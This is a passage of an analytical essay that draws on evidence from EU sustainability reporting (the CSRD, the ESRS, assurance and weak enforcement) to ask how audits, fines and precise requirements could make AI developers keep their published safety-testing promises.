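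The change in sectors between the samples cannot explain much of the increase. If the two new sectors made up two sevenths of the later sample, or 29 companies, and all 29 described their impacts, 65 of the other 71 companies (92%) would still have had to do so. The regional mix may even have hidden some improvement. Frank Bold's *Lessons from the first wave of CSRD disclosures* says the later sample included companies from Eastern as well as Western Europe, and EUKI's *Europe’s sustainability reporting rules are working* reports that companies in Central and Eastern Europe lagged on climate risks.

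The definition is a bigger problem, because the 2024 study did not accept lists of generic topics and Frank Bold does not say what counted in 2025. The ESRS require companies to describe their material impacts, so the 94% may partly measure whether they filled in a compulsory section. Rajabally wrote that most disclosures in the first 50 reports were still too vague and often did not explain how an issue affected people or the environment. That is hard to reconcile with a 94% result under the 2024 study's stricter definition.

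Other results suggest a real but smaller improvement. In the 2024 study, 33% of companies left out important categories of Scope 3 emissions, and in 2025 Frank Bold found 15% left out categories typical of their sector. The number of companies that disclosed information on due diligence almost doubled, but only 12 of the 100 clearly explained how due diligence informed their choice of material topics, and only nine clearly explained how they focused on the activities or places with the highest risks.

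Frank Bold also had a stake in the result. It supported the CSRD and published these figures as the European Parliament prepared to vote on weakening the law.

### Which of the two did the work?

The ESRS and compulsory assurance began together, so comparing 2024 with 2025 cannot separate their effects. Two other findings suggest that the standards contributed a good deal.

Many large companies paid for assurance before it was mandatory. Velte, in *Sustainability reporting regulations at the crossroads*, describes voluntary assurance as best practice on the European capital market from 2017, usually at the limited level because that cost less. For these companies, the main change in 2025 was the ESRS. If they improved as much as companies with no earlier assurance, the standards probably caused most of the improvement. Frank Bold could test this by recording which companies in its data had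 assurance in 2024.

Kosi and Relard also found improvement before either change took effect. They compared reports for 2020 with those for 2021 and 2022, after the European Commission proposed the CSRD. The 49 German companies in their sample that the old directive covered adopted more of the practices the CSRD would require. Voluntary reporting did not become more common among another 50 companies that expected to come under the CSRD later.

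However, from 2021 the EU's Taxonomy Regulation also required the covered companies to publish three new indicators of how much of their business was environmentally sustainable, which may account for some of the improvement. Frank Bold also found only 15% of companies describing their impacts in 2024, which suggests that they had not prepared thoroughly.

### Longer reports with familiar gaps

EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) reviewed the first reports under the ESRS, using 656 statements collected by 20 April 2025. A generative AI system answered set questions about each report, and analysts checked its answers by hand for 50 of the reports. EFRAG had drafted the standards it was assessing, but many of its findings are unflattering.

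Statements averaged about 115 pages and ranged from about 25 to about 440. The number of material topics explained only 4% of the variation in length, and company size explained 3%. Spanish and Italian companies wrote much longer statements than Nordic ones. On closer reading, EFRAG found that some long reports contained extended narrative or repeated the same material on policies, actions and targets. EFRAG gives no overall figure for boilerplate, so its review cannot be compared directly with ESMA's finding of boilerplate in 27% of statements under the directive.

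A new reporting duty may encourage boilerplate whatever the framework. Breijer and colleagues (2025), cited by Velte, found that companies newly subject to the old directive used boilerplate more often than companies that reported voluntarily. EY, which sells assurance, reviewed 200 early ESRS reports for its *CSRD Barometer* (2025) and similarly described them as written more to satisfy the rules than to communicate.

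The ESRS made reports easier to compare at a general level. All the statements followed the same broad structure, and most companies used the same list of topics. But the details varied widely. For example, 55% of companies claimed to have a climate transition plan, yet they did not consistently disclose the elements such a plan should contain.

A company can complete a human rights disclosure and still tell readers very little. In the 50 reports that analysts read by hand, 78% of companies gave the required information on severe human rights incidents in their own operations, but only 5% of those, or about two companies, reported any incident. The others may have had none, or may not have looked hard enough to find them. An auditor who checks that the figure matches the company's records would pass it either way.

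A year later, EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026) covered 905 statements. The average length fell to 95 pages, partly because the sample included more Nordic companies. Among companies in both reviews, it fell only from 108 to 103 pages. The share of companies with a climate transition plan rose to 69%. Companies considered an average of 6.4 of the ten topics material but set measurable targets for only 3.3.

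The findings on suppliers are the most relevant to ceremonial citation. Of the companies that considered supplier management material, 81% mentioned social or environmental criteria for choosing suppliers. EFRAG calls this "predominantly declarative", because companies usually asked suppliers to sign a code of conduct. Only a minority described corrective plans or procedures for dropping a supplier. Birch, the invented clothing company that never examined its suppliers, could still have asked them all to sign a code.

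Even some specific requirements had little effect. The ESRS require companies to report their average payment terms for small and medium-sized suppliers, since late payment can ruin a small firm. Only 7% of the companies in the same group gave this figure. Others said that their accounting systems could not identify small suppliers, that the matter was immaterial or that there was no single definition of a small firm. Auditors had given assurance on all of the companies' statements, so a large gap in disclosure remained even with both a mandatory standard and an audit.

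Companies also continued to ignore optional references. The European Commission had paid for a study of climate pathways by sector that companies could use in their transition plans, but they rarely cited it and relied instead on better-known sources, such as the International Energy Agency's scenarios.

EFRAG included only assured statements. Some companies in countries that had not yet written the CSRD into national law stopped publishing assured statements, and so dropped out of the second review. Comparing unassured ESRS reports with assured ones would help fill the empty combination in the table above.

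### Cutting the rules back

The CSRD was to cover about 49,000 companies, compared with 11,700 under the old directive. In February 2025, before most companies had published a first report under it, the Commission proposed to shrink it through the Omnibus I package of amendments. Two months later, the EU postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet begun.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) made the main cuts permanent. It entered into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law, according to a Council of the EU document. Under the new thresholds, given in the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, only companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million have to report.

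MyBusinessFuture's *CSRD Post-2026* (2026) reports that the Commission estimates about 5,000 companies remain in scope. If that is right, the strict law now covers fewer than half as many companies as the loose law it replaced. Some companies with 501 to 1,000 employees that had reported since 2018 no longer have to.

The standards are also shorter. The revised ESRS entered into force on 10 November 2026 and will apply to financial years from January 2027, according to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*. The Commission cut mandatory disclosures by more than 60%, removing those it considered least important and favouring numbers over narrative. It also dropped its plan for separate standards for each industry. Companies still have to report how they affect the world and how it affects them. Frank Bold's *Revised EU sustainability reporting standards adopted* criticises the cuts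 but accepts that the standards keep their core.

The EU also weakened the audit requirement. Under the original CSRD, assurance was to move from limited to reasonable in 2028, but the Omnibus removed that step. To Vima's *EU officially changes sustainability reporting and due diligence rules* reports that the Commission now has until July 2027 to adopt common standards for limited assurance. The Commission opened a consultation on drafts on 12 November 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026). Auditors have therefore checked two rounds of reports without a common EU assurance standard.

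The detail of the rules clearly provoked political opposition, but it was only part of the reason for the changes. Governments wanted to make European industry more competitive, and the Commission expected the changes to save companies about €6.3 billion. Velte, a critic of the Omnibus, attributes the new thresholds to lobbying. The EU also cut the number of companies covered even more sharply than the number of required disclosures, which suggests that the breadth of the rules provoked at least as much opposition as their detail.

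Some companies also opposed the Commission's plan to weaken the rules. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists Nestlé, Unilever and Signify among them. Large companies that had already paid for new reporting systems had less to gain from a rollback, and might lose an advantage over competitors that had not.

The Omnibus is a weak guide to how much opposition a detailed AI standard would meet, because such a standard would affect a handful of very large developers. Small firms in every region could complain to their governments about the CSRD. AI developers are fewer, but each has far more money for lobbying, and the law would affect its main product.

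### What the national audit rules show

National audit rules differed under the old directive, which could have provided a good test of assurance. But no study seems to directly compare companies in Italy, Spain and France, which required assurance, with companies in countries that did not.

The closest evidence is Velte's review of 47 studies of the EU's reporting rules, 38 of them on the old directive. The studies generally found that the directive increased the quantity of reporting, but the results for quality were less consistent. In the studies of single countries, mainly Italy and Spain, companies published significantly more after the directive, but the quality did not generally improve. One Italian study found no significant change in how often companies had to restate earlier figures.

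Italy and Spain had compulsory assurance and the strictest rules on frameworks. If either were enough to produce good reports, these countries should have had better reports than others. Studies of Poland and Germany, where assurance of the content was voluntary, found more reporting on corruption and human rights. But the studies measured different things, so they do not show that assurance had no effect. To test its effect, a researcher would have to apply one measure of quality to similar companies in, say, France and Germany, before and after 2017.

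Velte also mentions a more favourable result from Aboud and colleagues (2024), who found that the directive reduced "decoupling", the gap between what companies report about sustainability and how they perform. Most of the countries concerned did not require assurance, so something other than auditors must have helped narrow the gap.

Evidence from individual reports is less encouraging, since auditors approved dozens of energy companies' reports that departed significantly from GRI's standards. Auditors doing a limited check may confirm the figures a company published without looking for what it left out.

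### When the audit becomes a ceremony

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, developed a broader objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). He studied Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors can rarely observe the work of such organisations directly, so they examine the organisations' internal controls. The organisations respond by producing the records that auditors look for.

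Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. Staff may keep the audit separate from their work, with one team producing documents for the auditor while everyone else carries on as before. This resembles the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described. Or the audit may come to dominate the work, so that a hospital, for example, concentrates on what it can document and neglects what helps patients. In both cases the audit reassures outsiders. When a scandal shows that the reassurance was false, governments tend to demand more audits.

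For reporting, this means compulsory assurance could become a formality, like the report it checks. Birch could show an auditor its human rights policy, a signed code of conduct from every supplier and a training record for its buyers. The auditor could find all three in order even though nobody had asked whether the suppliers' workers were free to leave.

Power's argument has the same weakness as Meyer and Rowan's, because a clean audit can reflect either good work or only a convincing show of it. But if auditors never report a serious failure, and companies never change anything because of an audit, the audits are probably ceremonial. Illinois will require developers to publish the auditor's report, so readers will be able to apply this test there after a few years. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme polluted less after outside monitoring began, which is a reason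 not to dismiss audits altogether.

### What an AI auditor would need to see

In the earlier example, a developer promises to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons and to withhold any that score too high. An auditor could accept the developer's paperwork or look for evidence that is harder to produce for show.

| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence that is easy to stage | Evidence that is harder to stage |
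|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the test? | A written testing procedure | Dated logs of every run, including failed and abandoned ones |
| Did it test the model it released? | The model's name in a report | Records that match the tested version with the released one and list any later training |
| Did it try hard to bring out the dangerous ability? | A final score | The model's full answers, the tools and instructions it had, and a sample of tests that the auditor repeats |
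| Did the result affect the release? | Minutes recording approval | Drafts, messages and staff objections from before the decision |
| Did the safeguards work afterwards? | A description of the monitoring system | Incident records compared with the security logs of the systems involved |

The auditor would also need to interview staff without their managers present and choose which models and tests to examine, because a developer that selects the sample can prepare it. Some evidence, such as a model's detailed answers about pathogens, would be dangerous to copy, so it may be reasonable to make the auditor read it on site. But an auditor who can take hardly any notes will struggle to compare thousands of log entries.

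All this would establish only whether the developer kept its promise. An evaluator, an outside expert who tests the model itself, would have to judge whether the test was any good. CSIS found that lawmakers do not agree on whether to require such evaluations. A Michigan bill would require independent evaluation, but it is not close to final approval, and the EU's AI Act does not require it.

An auditor also needs a precise promise to check. Even with all the records in the table, an auditor could hardly show that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate testing". Better auditing therefore depends partly on how precise the requirements are in the standard or the developer's own document.

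### How authorities enforced the directive

Vague rules caused the same difficulty for regulators. Frank Bold examined the reports of 300 companies in Central, Eastern and Southern Europe, all from industries with a large effect on the climate. About 30% gave enough detail on climate and about 10% on other environmental matters, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Around 70 companies gave too little or no information on subjects the directive made compulsory.

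Frank Bold then chose the 31 worst statements and formally asked the national authorities to act. No authority indicated that it would go beyond an initial examination to a step that could lead to a penalty or a formal notice. Most countries had no transparent procedure for complainants to find out what the authority had done.

The authorities believed they could not judge the quality of a report under such flexible requirements. According to Frank Bold, some would not act even when a company in a high-emitting industry had published nothing on climate. The law did not require them to hold back in such cases, because the environment was a compulsory subject. Vague requirements may have prevented the authorities from acting in some cases, but some authorities may also have used them as an excuse.

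ESMA's figures for 2018 show slightly more activity, but regulators took few formal actions, and these were corrections rather than fines. Enforcement was weaker in some countries than in others. Kosi and Relard describe Germany's financial regulator as strict and expect German companies to comply with the CSRD because breaking the rules is expensive there.

They also cite studies from Spain, Norway, Poland and the United States, which generally found that companies complied more when they faced high penalties and regulators monitored them adequately. This supports the view that free choice was only part of the directive's problem, because a company that expects no consequences can ignore a compulsory standard almost as easily as an optional one.

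### When does a fine change the decision?

A developer that thinks only about money gains by not applying its own safety framework when

*C* > *p* × (*F* + *L*)

where *C* is the cost of applying the framework, *p* is the chance that someone detects the failure, *F* is the total fine and *L* is the loss from damage to its reputation. The loss of reputation is inside the brackets because customers can react only if they find out.

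SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. All other figures in the table, including the $5 million annual cost of applying the framework, are invented.

| Case | Cost of applying | Chance of detection | Total fine | Loss of reputation | Expected loss | Gain from not applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | $5m | 10% | $1m | $0 | $0.1m | $4.9m |
| Certain detection | $5m | 100% | $1m | $0 | $1m | $4m |
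| Twenty violations | $5m | 10% | $20m | $0 | $2m | $3m |
| Twenty violations and a good audit | $5m | 50% | $20m | $0 | $10m | −$5m |
| Customers leave | $5m | 10% | $1m | $60m | $6.1m | −$1.1m |
| Cheaper programme | $0.5m | 10% | $1m | $0 | $0.1m | $0.4m |
| Much larger fine | $5m | 10% | $300m | $0 | $30m | −$25m |

A single $1 million fine cannot justify a $5 million programme, even if detection is certain. If the programme cost $500,000, the fine would justify it only if the chance of detection rose above 50%. The outcome depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a developer skipped one promised test on 20 models, the court might find one violation or 20.

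Audits and fines strengthen each other. With 20 violations, an audit that raises the chance of detection from 10% to 50% turns an expected gain of $3 million into an expected loss of $5 million. With one violation, the same audit would raise the expected loss by only $400,000. The yearly audit that Illinois will require is therefore worth much more where the possible fine is large.

The last row uses roughly the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion. With that fine, applying the framework is cheaper than not applying it if the chance of detection exceeds about 1.7%. But a developer would expect a small fine for a minor lapse, not the maximum.

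Damage to a developer's reputation could matter more than any fine in California. A hospital or government department might cancel a large contract after learning that a developer had skipped its safety tests. But customers may quickly forgive the developer of a popular product, and lost business is harder to estimate than a fine. The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI were easy to make because the evidence was public. Outsiders can therefore raise the chance of detection without the state's help, but only for promises that can be checked against public evidence.

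The formula also leaves out a third option, publishing a weaker framework. In the example, this would save the developer the same $5 million and it would face no fine, however high the maximum. Larger penalties therefore need to come with minimum requirements, or they will mainly lead developers to promise less.

Companies may also respond to penalties by hiding more. Kosi and Relard cite a study of Spanish companies by Criado-Jiménez and colleagues (2008), who found that stricter rules and enforcement can lead companies to conceal bad news in more complex ways. The chance of detection in the formula would then fall as the fine rose. An AI developer could lower that chance by keeping fewer test logs, so a legislature that increases the fine should also require developers to keep their records.
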